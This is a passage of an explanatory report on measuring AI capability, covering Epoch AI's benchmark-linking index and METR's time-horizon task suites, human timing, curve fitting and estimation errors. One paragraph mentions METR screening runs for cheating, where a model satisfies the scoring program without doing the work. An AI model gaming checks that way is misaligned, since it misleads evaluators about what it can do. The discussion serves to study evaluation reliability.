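Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such unevenness with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for the most variation between models. The analysis covers benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The main component accounts for about half of the variation. It gives all the main benchmarks positive and fairly similar weights, so it measures general ability much as the ECI does.

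The next component gives high weights to tests of computer use, such as OSWorld and The Agent Company, and negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five highest-scoring models on it are all Claude models and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". The component is only slightly larger than random data of the same shape would produce, and many of the scores in the analysis were missing and were filled in from similar models. This is fairly weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the uneven results for Claude models that Ho and colleagues found in their fit.

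Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software show how a link can depend on the model used to make it. A software index of 167 means that a model performs on software benchmarks as a typical model with a general index of 167 would. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a general index of 166 but a software index of 164, and Claude Fable 5.1 a general index of 164 but a software index of 167. Suppose Epoch AI placed a new software benchmark using only GPT-6 Astra, with the slope already known. GPT-6 Astra would do worse than its general index predicts, so the benchmark would look 2 points too hard. If Epoch AI used only Claude Fable 5.1, the benchmark would look 3 points too easy. The choice of common model would therefore change the benchmark's estimated difficulty by 5 points, even without noise.

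Adding more models from the same developer would not reduce the bias, and it would make the link look better supported than it is. Grouping the prediction errors by developer can reveal this bias. If one company's models all score above the curve on a benchmark while the others score below it, refitting without that company's models shows how much the benchmark's estimated difficulty changes.

The mix of benchmarks can change the size of an index point as well as the position of particular models, because the two anchor models are at opposite ends of the component. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is among the five models at the Claude end, and GPT-5 is among the five at the other. Adding computer-use benchmarks with scores for both would therefore tend to narrow the estimated gap between them, while adding hard mathematics tests would tend to widen it. If the gap narrowed by 5%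 and a model at 174 stayed the same distance above Claude 3.5 Sonnet before rescaling, its index value would rise to 176.3.

Question-level data suggest that the single-ability assumption is useful but incomplete. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. A structure with one general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark predicted held-out data better than a single general ability did, scoring 0.95 against 0.90 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper also found that some questions' results stayed correlated after accounting for ability, so a benchmark's questions provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

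High correlations between benchmarks are only partial evidence that a link can be trusted. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. But Epoch AI also notes that models released years apart score differently on almost any task, so benchmarks whose scores cover a long period will correlate strongly even if they rank current models differently. The relevant test of a new link is therefore whether its benchmarks rank models of roughly the same age similarly.

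### Too little overlap

A fit can be precise within each of two groups of benchmarks and still leave the distance between the groups uncertain. Anthropic's internal version of the ECI has this problem. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes covering Anthropic's assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and applied it to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, but most of the benchmarks are internal. The two sets of data have few links, so Anthropic's values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, even though both use the same method.

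Running more outside models on the internal tests would help link those tests to the public scale, especially if the models came from different developers and varied in strength. Ten thousand extra scores on internal tests would fix the positions of those tests relative to one another, but the whole set could still be shifted or stretched on the public scale if the few models that took both internal and public tests had unusual scores.

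Counting the models that two benchmarks share can overstate their overlap. Hardy and colleagues note that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified copies of a few base models. Five versions of one model share its strengths and weaknesses, so they may provide little more information for placing a benchmark than one version would.

Results listed under the same name can also come from different systems. Yang and colleagues accept a robot-control system as a link only if they can verify that both results belong to the same system, because a false link would shift an entire benchmark, which is worse than having no link. The same problem arises with language models when one laboratory runs a model with high reasoning effort and another runs it with low effort, or when questions that a model refuses are sent to an older model.

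Some links are never made because nobody can run the test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified ARC-AGI tests on Claude Fable 5. Company policy would have required Anthropic to retain the questions, and the foundation did not want to expose its private test set.

### Predicting a hidden benchmark

All of these problems should make a model's scores on old benchmarks worse at predicting its score on a new one. A more general test could therefore take a model with scores on several benchmarks, hide all its results on one of them, refit the scale, and predict the hidden results from the remaining ones.

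Yang and colleagues did this for robot manipulation. Their data cover 44 policies (programs that control a robot) on four simulated benchmarks, with 395,092 trials in total. Of these, 25 were tested on at least two benchmarks, which gave 61 cases to hide. The table shows the average error in a policy's predicted score. The baseline is the average score of the other policies on the same tasks, and the averages-based model follows the method of Ho and colleagues.

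| Hidden benchmark | Yang and colleagues' model, fitted to individual tasks | Model fitted to benchmark averages | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo | 3.9 points | 4.4 points | 9.8 points |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 9.6 points | 8.0 points | 18.5 points |
| LIBERO | 6.4 points | 5.5 points | 7.5 points |
| SimplerEnv | 9.4 points | 10.1 points | 15.5 points |
| All 61 cases | 6.8 points | 6.4 points | 11.9 points |

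The method behind the ECI therefore did about as well as a more detailed one, and much better than the baseline. This is encouraging for indices that have only average scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, an error of 6.4 percentage points corresponds to about 1.2 index points in the middle of the range and about 3.4 at a score of 90%.

A link's error is more informative when compared with the error of a baseline guess that ignores the policy's ability. The link to RoboTwin 2.0 has an error of 8.0 points, which is less than half the baseline error. The link to LIBERO has a smaller error of 5.5 points, but that is only about a quarter below the baseline. LIBERO is nearly saturated, with most policies scoring close to the top, so even the baseline guess is off by only 7.5 points.

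Predicting results on one benchmark from results on only one other can locate a weak link. RoboDojo and RoboTwin 2.0 both use two robot arms, and results on RoboDojo alone cut the prediction error on RoboTwin 2.0 from 18.5 points to 8.3. LIBERO uses one arm, and predictions of RoboTwin 2.0 from LIBERO alone were worse than the baseline. The link between the one-arm and two-arm benchmarks also rests on little data, since only 13 of the 44 policies had taken both kinds. One policy, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 97% of its LIBERO trials but ranked only 38th of 44 in general ability, probably because its developers had trained a separate version for LIBERO.

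More trials would not have helped much. When Yang and colleagues kept a random 1% of the trials, the ranking still correlated at 0.95 with the full one. Comparisons across the two groups are limited by which policies were tested on which benchmarks.

A good link must pass the hidden-benchmark test, but passing doesn't prove that the link is right. Suppose every model performs on a new benchmark as if it were three index points less able, because nobody has optimised for it yet. The fit will set the benchmark's difficulty three points too high and still predict every model's score on it very well. Yang and colleagues make the same point about their own scale, which rests on the assumption that a reference group of policies does as well on each benchmark, on average, as its general ability predicts. No data can confirm this assumption, because a different one would give identical predictions.

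The test is also easier than linking a new benchmark. When Yang and colleagues hid one policy's results, the other policies' results still showed how hard the benchmark was, often across a wide range of scores. A new benchmark at the frontier may have no high scores at all. Researchers could measure this floor problem directly by hiding every score above, say, 20% on a benchmark that models have since mastered, placing the benchmark using only the low scores, and then trying to predict the high ones.

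### When the index itself saturates

The scale has no upper limit, but even good links don't help if the best models have outgrown nearly all the benchmarks on it. The table estimates how much room for improvement is left on four well-known benchmarks, whether or not each still counts towards the index. The figures for ARC-AGI and WeirdML come from Epoch AI's published curves. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports Epoch AI's measured score for FrontierMath, and Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the score for Humanity's Last Exam. The last column extends those two scores to an index value of 174 using slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, assuming that a perfect score is possible.

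| Benchmark | Score at about 162.5 | Expected score at 174 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 97% (expected) | 99.8% |
| FrontierMath, tiers 1 to 3 | 87% (Claude Fable 5) | 94% to 99% |
| WeirdML | 80% (expected) | 91% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 53% (Claude Fable 5) | 74% to 93% |

A model at 162.5 on the index still scores between 10% and 90% on three of the four benchmarks. At 174, only Humanity's Last Exam is likely to be in that range, and even that depends on its slope. FrontierMath's hardest tier also has little room left, since Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on it. Claude Opus 4.5, about 12 index points weaker, had scored below 10%.

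Epoch AI's inclusion rule implies that Claude Fable 5.2, which has an index value of 174, had normalised scores between 0.1 and 0.9 on at least four benchmarks. The true number may be higher, but most of the 41 benchmarks in the index are older, easier tests that probably contribute very little at this level of capability.

With only four informative benchmarks, each one has a large influence on a model's index value. Suppose the four imply abilities of 170, 172, 174 and 180 and count equally. The average is 174, but it drops to 172 without the last benchmark. If that benchmark was linked near the floor, the two-point difference may be linking error. Removing each informative benchmark in turn and seeing how much the leading models' values change is therefore a good check on the top of the index.

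The trend on a saturated test flattens, but an index that runs out of benchmarks can stop entirely. Under Epoch AI's rule, a model that scores above 90% on every benchmark gets no index value, so the series ends at the last model weak enough to measure. Before that point, the highest-scoring models would probably have wider intervals and larger revisions.

Avoiding this means adding harder benchmarks early, which brings back the floor problem. A benchmark with a difficulty of 184 and a slope of 0.139 would give a model at 174 a score of 20%. A model at 169 would score 11%, and one at 162 would score under 5%, so only scores from the few strongest models could be used to place the benchmark with any accuracy. With a slope of 0.08, the same three models would score 31%, 23% and 15%. The lower slope would separate the leading models less sharply, but scores from many more models could be used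 to link the benchmark.

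## Adding longer tasks to a time-horizon suite

A time horizon avoids this floor problem because human working time sets each task's difficulty. To extend the scale upwards, METR writes longer tasks, works out how long they take people, and runs models on them. Its choices at each step affect the resulting horizons.

### Writing the task

Each task consists of written instructions, a way to submit a solution, and a program that checks whether the solution succeeds. METR makes its tasks self-contained, so neither a person nor a model needs to know the project beforehand. TH1 and TH1.1 combine 66 very short tasks with longer ones from two collections, HCAST and RE-Bench. HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research problems.

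Automatic scoring applies the same standard to every attempt and makes it practical to score thousands of runs, but it restricts the suite to work that a program can check. METR rates its tasks on sixteen "messiness" factors, which are features that make real work less tidy than a test. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the average task scores 3.2 out of 16 and none scores above 8. METR found that models do worse on the messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program does the scoring.

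A long task also has to be more than a series of short ones. METR counts a set of 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each take one problem. Searching ten million words for a few facts doesn't count as a long task either, since many people could divide up the text. METR's typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

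Without this rule, a suite could seem to measure long work while really measuring reliability on short work. Suppose a model solves 80% of one-hour problems, and a "ten-hour task" requires it to solve ten independent one-hour problems. It would complete the task only about 11% of the time (0.8^10).

### Timing people

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks. Most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they average about five years of relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the original study, notes that they earned bonuses for speed or success. Each task typically gets about four attempts (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

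The task's length is the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts. If one person succeeds in two hours and another in eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5. The geometric mean suits completion times because they tend to differ between people by multiples rather than by fixed amounts. It also keeps one very slow attempt from dominating the result.

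#### Whose time counts

The workers METR times are skilled but new to the project, like freelancers or new employees. This makes the comparison fair, because the models are new to the project too. But METR points out that its times are probably longer than an expert would need for similar work in their own job. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours.

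*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* identifies two biases in the other direction. Rewards for speed make people faster than usual, and leaving out failures removes many of the people who found the task hardest. These points don't contradict METR's, because METR compares its workers with people who already know the project.

Leaving out failed attempts can make a task's estimated length much shorter. Suppose two people finish a task in four and nine hours, while two others give up after ten and twelve. METR's method gives a length of six hours. If the other two had finished when they gave up, the length would have been 8.1 hours, and they would presumably have needed longer. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

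The argument for estimating a task's length only from people's successful attempts is that a failed attempt doesn't show how long success would have taken, and people may give up for reasons unrelated to difficulty. The argument against is that a model's failures lower its success rate, while people's failures don't affect the task's length. This difference matters most for long tasks if people fail them more often.

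ErnestScribbler also raises the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they should compared with the easy ones, which could change the measured doubling time. The public data aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

#### Measured and estimated times

METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, because either nobody attempted the task or too few people succeeded. For those tasks, it used an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking that the task worked.

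METR compared single human attempts with estimates on tasks that had both. About 80% of the attempt times fell within a factor of three of the task's true length, while 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of four. The table applies the underlying error figures to a task listed at ten hours.

| Evidence for the ten-hour length | 80% range for the true length |
|---|---|
| An estimate | 2.6 to 38 hours |
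| One successful attempt | 3.7 to 27 hours |
| Two successful attempts | 4.9 to 20 hours |
| Four successful attempts | 6.1 to 16 hours |

A single successful attempt is therefore only somewhat better than an estimate, but four are much better. The table may overstate the accuracy of the estimates, because METR could check them only on tasks somebody had completed. Estimates may be worse for tasks nobody has finished.

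Estimates of human completion time are still hard to avoid for long tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that getting two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Using only tasks with measured human times would make the task lengths more reliable but remove most of the long tasks needed to test the best models.

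### Running the models

METR connects each model to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it work through a task over many steps. METR chooses and adjusts the scaffold on a small set of development tasks, then runs the model on a larger, separate set. This helps each model perform well without tuning the scaffold to the tasks that determine the model's time horizon.

METR currently runs the model six times on each task, although it described eight runs as typical in its March 2026 analysis. More runs give a more precise estimate of the success rate on one task, but they can't show how the model would do on a different task of the same length. If a model always passes one ten-hour task and always fails another, running it a hundred times on each would add almost no information, and testing it on more ten-hour tasks would help much more.

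Next, METR checks for cheating, such as satisfying the scoring program without doing the work. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff look for others by hand, and several reviewers decide whether to change a run's score. METR also checks whether the token budget, the limit on how much text the model can process and produce, was large enough. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a long task may have failed because of the budget rather than a lack of ability.

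The time a model takes doesn't affect its horizon. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for ten hours.

### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time and a success rate for each task, and fits the time-horizon curve to them for each model. In terms of the odds of success, the curve is:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t)

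Here p is the expected success rate, and h, t and β are the horizon, the task's human time and the slope, as before.

Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its odds of success are four to one on the short tasks and one to four on the long ones. The curve through these two points has a horizon of four hours, the geometric mean of one and sixteen, and a slope of 1, which means that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. The model should therefore succeed on 67% of two-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour ones.

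The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. The 80% horizon in this example is one hour. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because estimating it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the estimate.

With real data, no curve passes through every point. METR chooses the h and β that maximise the weighted log-likelihood, a measure of how well the curve predicts the results:

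Σ w[S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)], where w = 1/√n

S is the model's actual success rate on a task, and n is the number of tasks in its family, a group of similar tasks. TH1.1 has about 80 families of between one and twenty tasks. Each task has a weight of 1/√n, so in a family of sixteen each task has a weight of 1/4 and the family has a total weight of 4. Without weights, sixteen similar tasks would count as much as sixteen unrelated ones. The square root is a compromise, because giving every family a total weight of 1 would waste most of the information in the large families.

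To calculate a confidence interval, METR repeatedly draws random samples of task families, tasks within them and attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve each time. This shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite. The calculation treats the human times as exact. When ErnestScribbler added uncertainty about those times, the intervals became 14% wider.

The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on TH1.1 by allowing the relationship to bend, and found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is fairly good news for extending the suite, because the tasks METR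 is now adding are much longer than 30 minutes. But TH1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours, so it can't show whether the relationship stays steady beyond that.

### From TH1 to TH1.1

Most tasks in TH1 took people eight hours or less, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives as the reason for adding much longer ones. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that TH1.1 increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

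| Tasks | TH1 (March 2025) | TH1.1 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Very short tasks | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 170 | 228 |
| Of these, 8 hours or longer | 14 | 31 |

The added long tasks made horizon estimates for strong models more precise. On TH1, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 50 minutes, the figure quoted in the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026). The upper end of the confidence interval was 4.4 times the point estimate on TH1, but only 2.3 times on TH1.1.

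METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* counts 96 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks with measured times, which leaves 66 with estimates, including 26 of the long tasks. The lengths of 84% of the long tasks are therefore estimates, compared with about 31% for the shorter HCAST and RE-Bench tasks.

The narrower interval for Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't reflect this weakness, because METR's calculation treats task lengths as exact. Adding tasks therefore narrows the interval even if their lengths are badly wrong. The improvement is still real, since a horizon based on 31 long tasks depends less on any one of them. But if experts tend to overestimate how long these tasks take, adding more estimated tasks won't correct the error.

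#### Removing and changing tasks

METR also removed 15 tasks and updated 53. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the new suite, describes the removed tasks as flawed. Removing such tasks makes sense because a flaw can be mistaken for difficulty. If one in five sixteen-hour tasks is impossible because of a bug, even a perfect model will succeed on only 80% of them. A loophole can make a task look too easy, since models can pass it without the skill it is meant to test.

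If staff looked for flaws mainly in tasks that strong models fail, they would find a larger share of the bugs that lower scores than of the loopholes that raise them, and removing the flawed tasks they found would bias time horizons upward. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) lists removing tasks based on their results as a possible source of bias in its analysis of METR's data. It is fairer to check every task of a given length in the same way, including those that models pass.

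TH1.1 therefore differs from TH1 in more than its long tasks. The two suites share 155 tasks. If the 53 updated tasks are among them, only 102 of TH1.1's 228 tasks are unchanged. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* found that only 1,707 of the 24,008 runs in the public TH1.1 data, about 7%, appear in the TH1 data. A change in a model's horizon between the suites could therefore come from the new tasks, the edits to old ones or differences between the runs.

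### TH2 and the 27-hour result

By early 2026, METR was describing TH1.1 as nearly saturated. Its November 2026 update added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on the harder tasks with checkable answers.

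A model with a 27-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled newcomer 27 hours, or just over three eight-hour working days. TH1.1 could not have supported this result because METR considered horizons above 16 hours on that suite unreliable.

The accuracy of a horizon estimate depends on the accuracy of the task lengths. If every length were 25% too high, a measured horizon of 27 hours should be 21.6 hours. Like linking error, this error would affect every model measured on the new tasks, and METR could not remove it by doing more runs.

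#### Joining old and new tasks

Since both suites measure task length by how long humans take, researchers can fit one curve to all the tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks and 67% of eight-hour tasks. A curve through these points gives a horizon of 16 hours, although the model has never attempted a task that long. It then succeeds on half of a set of 32-hour tasks, whereas the curve predicted a third. Fitting all three groups with equal weight raises the horizon to about 30 hours. The model is the same, but the estimate now uses results from 32-hour tasks instead of extrapolating from tasks of eight hours or less.

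Weak models hardly need to attempt the new tasks. Nguyen and Fithian give GPT-4 a horizon of four minutes. With a slope of 1, it would succeed on about one in 480 tasks that are 32 hours long, so running it on them would add almost no information.

Fitting one curve to both suites works only if tasks of the same length are about equally hard in each. Suppose the model above succeeds on 67% of the old eight-hour tasks but only 50% of the new ones. With a slope of 1, the new tasks are as hard for it as old tasks that take twice as long. A single curve would hide this difference, and the horizon would depend on how many tasks came from each suite.

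The alternative is to fit a separate curve to the new tasks. This prevents differences between the suites from distorting the result, but it uses less data, and the new horizons may not continue the old series. The best check is to run the same models on tasks of similar length from both suites, which is the most direct way to find out whether hour-long tasks are equally hard for models in both.

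### Testing work that is hard to score

Even very long, automatically scored tasks leave out much of what researchers do, such as choosing which question to study. This gap may grow as models improve, because developers train them partly by rewarding success, which is easiest when a program can check the answer. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on real tasks set by its employees than on the more checkable tasks in METR's original suite.

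METR's November update therefore included separate tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. But they graded newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

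These results are difficult to turn into a time horizon. Fitting the curve requires a clear success or failure for each attempt, and estimating the task's length requires knowing which people succeeded. With an evaluation design, both depend on the standard the graders set. A stricter grader would record fewer model successes, and the human time for the task might also be longer if only the slower, more careful designs passed. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

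## Reading a time horizon near the top of the suite

Even on work that a program can score, time horizons become unstable well before a model solves every task. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually passes and tasks that it usually fails. Successes on long tasks set a rough lower limit on the horizon, and failures set a rough upper limit. As a model nears the top of the suite, failures become scarce, so the upper limit becomes unreliable first.

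### Few long tasks and few failures

Claude Opus 4.6 reached this point in February 2026. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in METR's suite that would take people more than eight hours. The model solved four of them reliably and ten some of the time, and it never solved the other five, so the upper limit on its horizon depended mostly on the 15 tasks it didn't solve reliably.

Suppose that ten 16-hour tasks determine a model's estimate, and that the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles. This slope corresponds to a β of 0.87 in the earlier formula. It is realistic, because the horizons METR (2026) obtained when fitting a single slope to all models imply a slope of about 0.58.

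A model that solves five of the ten tasks has a horizon of 16 hours. If it solves six, its odds of success rise from 1 to 1.5, and the horizon moves by:

ln(1.5)/0.6 = 0.68 doublings, or a factor of 2^0.68 ≈ 1.6

Solving one more task therefore raises the horizon from 16 hours to about 26. The table extends this example and includes a steeper slope for comparison.

| Tasks solved out of ten | Horizon with a slope of 0.6 | Horizon with a slope of 0.8 |
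|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 6 | 26 hours | 23 hours |
| 7 | 43 hours | 33 hours |
| 8 | 79 hours | 53 hours |
| 9 | 203 hours | 107 hours |
| 10 | No upper limit | No upper limit |

Each extra success changes the estimate more than the one before. With a slope of 0.6, the ninth success multiplies the horizon by about 2.5. Luck matters a lot even in the middle of the table. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task would solve between three and seven of them about 89% of the time, and those results correspond to horizons from 6 to 43 hours.

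METR's real estimates use the whole suite, which steadies them somewhat, but single tasks still had a large effect on the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the first estimate of about 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20 hours.

METR found a similar sensitivity when it left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available. For most models, this changed the horizon by 5% to 10%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it cut the horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, which has only five tasks in the suite. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time, compared with 0% to 50% for Claude Opus 4.5.

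The gap between public and private tasks more likely reflects the influence of a few tasks than memorisation. Five tasks can account for nearly five hours of a twelve-hour horizon. Although such a gap can be a sign that a model has seen the answers, Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Claude Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other optimisation problems, and the RE-Bench tasks are of this kind.

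The suite had too few relevant tasks even before models saturated it. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the best models' horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, and that the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Those estimates were also noisy, but the models mostly failed the suite's longer tasks, which kept the upper confidence limits from becoming extremely high.

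### A 50% point beyond the data

TH1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours. If a model passes more than half of the longest tasks, its 50% horizon lies beyond the data and has to be extrapolated, so it depends on the slope of the fitted curve.

As a second example, suppose a model succeeds on 75% of 16-hour tasks, the longest it has attempted, so its odds of success are three to one. With a slope of 0.6, the odds fall to one to one after ln(3)/0.6 = 1.83 more doublings of task length, at about 57 hours. With a slope of 0.8 and the same results at 16 hours, they fall to one to one after 1.37 doublings, at about 41 hours.

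The slope in such a case comes from shorter tasks, including very easy ones, and careless mistakes on those can lengthen the horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A 90% success rate where the curve predicts 99.9% counts heavily against the fit, so the fitted curve becomes flatter. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

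METR demonstrated this by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. Although the change only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The published horizons imply a slope of about 0.41 per doubling of task length, and the altered ones imply roughly 0.65. In the second illustration, a slope of 0.41 would put the horizon at about 100 hours.

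METR also tried eleven other ways of relating success to task length. One caps predicted success at 99.5%, so a failure on an easy task affects the estimate less. Another uses the same slope for every model, and others assume no particular curve. Across reasonable methods, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. Most other models' horizons varied less.

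To compare the methods, METR repeatedly left out a family of tasks, refitted the curve and predicted the model's results on the missing family. The single-slope version predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian later also found that it beat METR's standard version on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. The single-slope version gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, so the published figure of 12 hours looks somewhat high, although the lower value is well within its confidence interval.

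### How the 2026 record changed

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on February 20, 2026, with a time horizon of about 14.5 hours, the longest it had published. Aigazine reported that the 95% confidence interval ran from six hours to nearly 98 hours. METR's David Rein warned on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

On March 3, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. It had applied regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values, to the slope, β. The calculation scored each curve on how well its horizon and slope explained the results, then subtracted a multiple of β². That multiple was large enough to make every curve too flat.

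Flattening a curve moves its 50% point away from the middle of the data. The mistake therefore tended to shorten the horizons of weak models, whose 50% points are among the short tasks, and it lengthened those of strong models, whose 50% points are among the long tasks. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

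The correction was small compared with the uncertainty METR had already published, but the published intervals didn't account for this kind of error. They show how much the estimate would vary with a different sample of tasks and attempts, and every one of those samples went through the same faulty calculation. The mistake moved the estimates for all the strongest models in the same direction.

The corrected interval is also lopsided, with an upper end 5.5 times the estimate and a lower end less than half of it. The lower end is more useful because Claude Opus 4.6 had passed many long tasks. At 5.3 hours, it is still more than twice the 2 hours 17 minutes that METR gives for GPT-5, so the data support a large improvement since August 2025. They give much weaker support to a sudden acceleration in early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was double that of GPT-5.2, a model only two months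 older. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that TH1.1 measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Nguyen and Fithian, this was the last model added to the TH1.1 series.

A model's time horizon can be hard to bound from above even when it is well below the suite's 30-hour limit. By a rough calculation with a slope of 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon should still pass about 37% of 30-hour tasks, so the suite has no tasks that the model would nearly always fail. A model with a one-hour horizon should pass only about 5% of 30-hour tasks, so the same suite gives a clear upper limit on its horizon.

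The notice applies more to the exact figure than to the evidence behind it. A reading of 20 hours on TH1.1 is still good evidence that a model can do many tasks that are several hours long, but it isn't enough to tell whether that model is ahead of one with a reading of 30 hours.

### What the longer tasks repaired

On TH1.1, a model with a time horizon just under 30 hours should pass nearly half of even the longest tasks, so the suite would have almost no tasks longer than its horizon. TH2 adds tasks that take people much longer, so such a model can again be tested on tasks it usually fails as well as tasks it usually passes.

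Suppose the model in the second illustration, which solved 75% of 16-hour tasks, also attempts some 64-hour tasks and solves 40% of them. The curve through both results has a slope of 0.75 and crosses 50% at 44 hours. The slope now comes from the tasks closest to the horizon, so failures on five-minute tasks affect the estimate much less. The estimate is still far from exact. The horizon would have been 35 hours if the model had solved 30% of the 64-hour tasks, and 64 hours if it had solved 50%.

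When a suite lacks harder tasks, researchers sometimes have to assume that the model would fail them. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how well the model does without writing out its reasoning, using a separate suite of 37 benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5, and the logistic curve no longer fitted GPT-6 Astra's results well. To get a rough estimate, the paper added ten imaginary benchmarks with human times from two to 96 hours and gave the model 0% on all of them.

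That assumption is fairly safe for a 96-hour task attempted without written reasoning but less so for a two-hour one, and the shorter imaginary benchmarks most affect where the curve falls. Real attempts on longer tasks replace the assumption with evidence, which was the main benefit of TH2 for METR. They also make the estimate depend more on how long humans take to complete very long tasks, which is the hardest to measure.

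### Errors in the human times

Uncertainty about how long humans take on the tasks widened the confidence intervals for the models' time horizons by 14% in ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis. The increase is modest because independent errors in different tasks partly cancel, and because the choice of tasks already makes the intervals wide.

Errors don't cancel if they go in the same direction on every task. The reanalysis found that if METR's human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The true value of a 12-hour horizon would then be about 5 or 28 hours.

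METR's omission of failed human attempts could be one source of such an error. ErnestScribbler found that counting them raised time horizons by 28% to 47%, which would put a 12-hour horizon at about 15 to 18 hours.

Random errors in task lengths have the opposite effect on the strongest models. If METR lists some three-hour tasks and some 30-hour tasks at ten hours, success appears to depend less on length than it does. The fitted curve is then too flat, which moves a strong model's 50% point to a longer task length, as the regularisation mistake did.

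The estimated lengths of the longest tasks are also likely to include more overestimates than underestimates. Suppose METR's errors are equally likely to double or halve a task's length. A 15-hour task would then be estimated at either 30 hours or 7.5 hours, and only the overestimate would place it among the longest in the suite.

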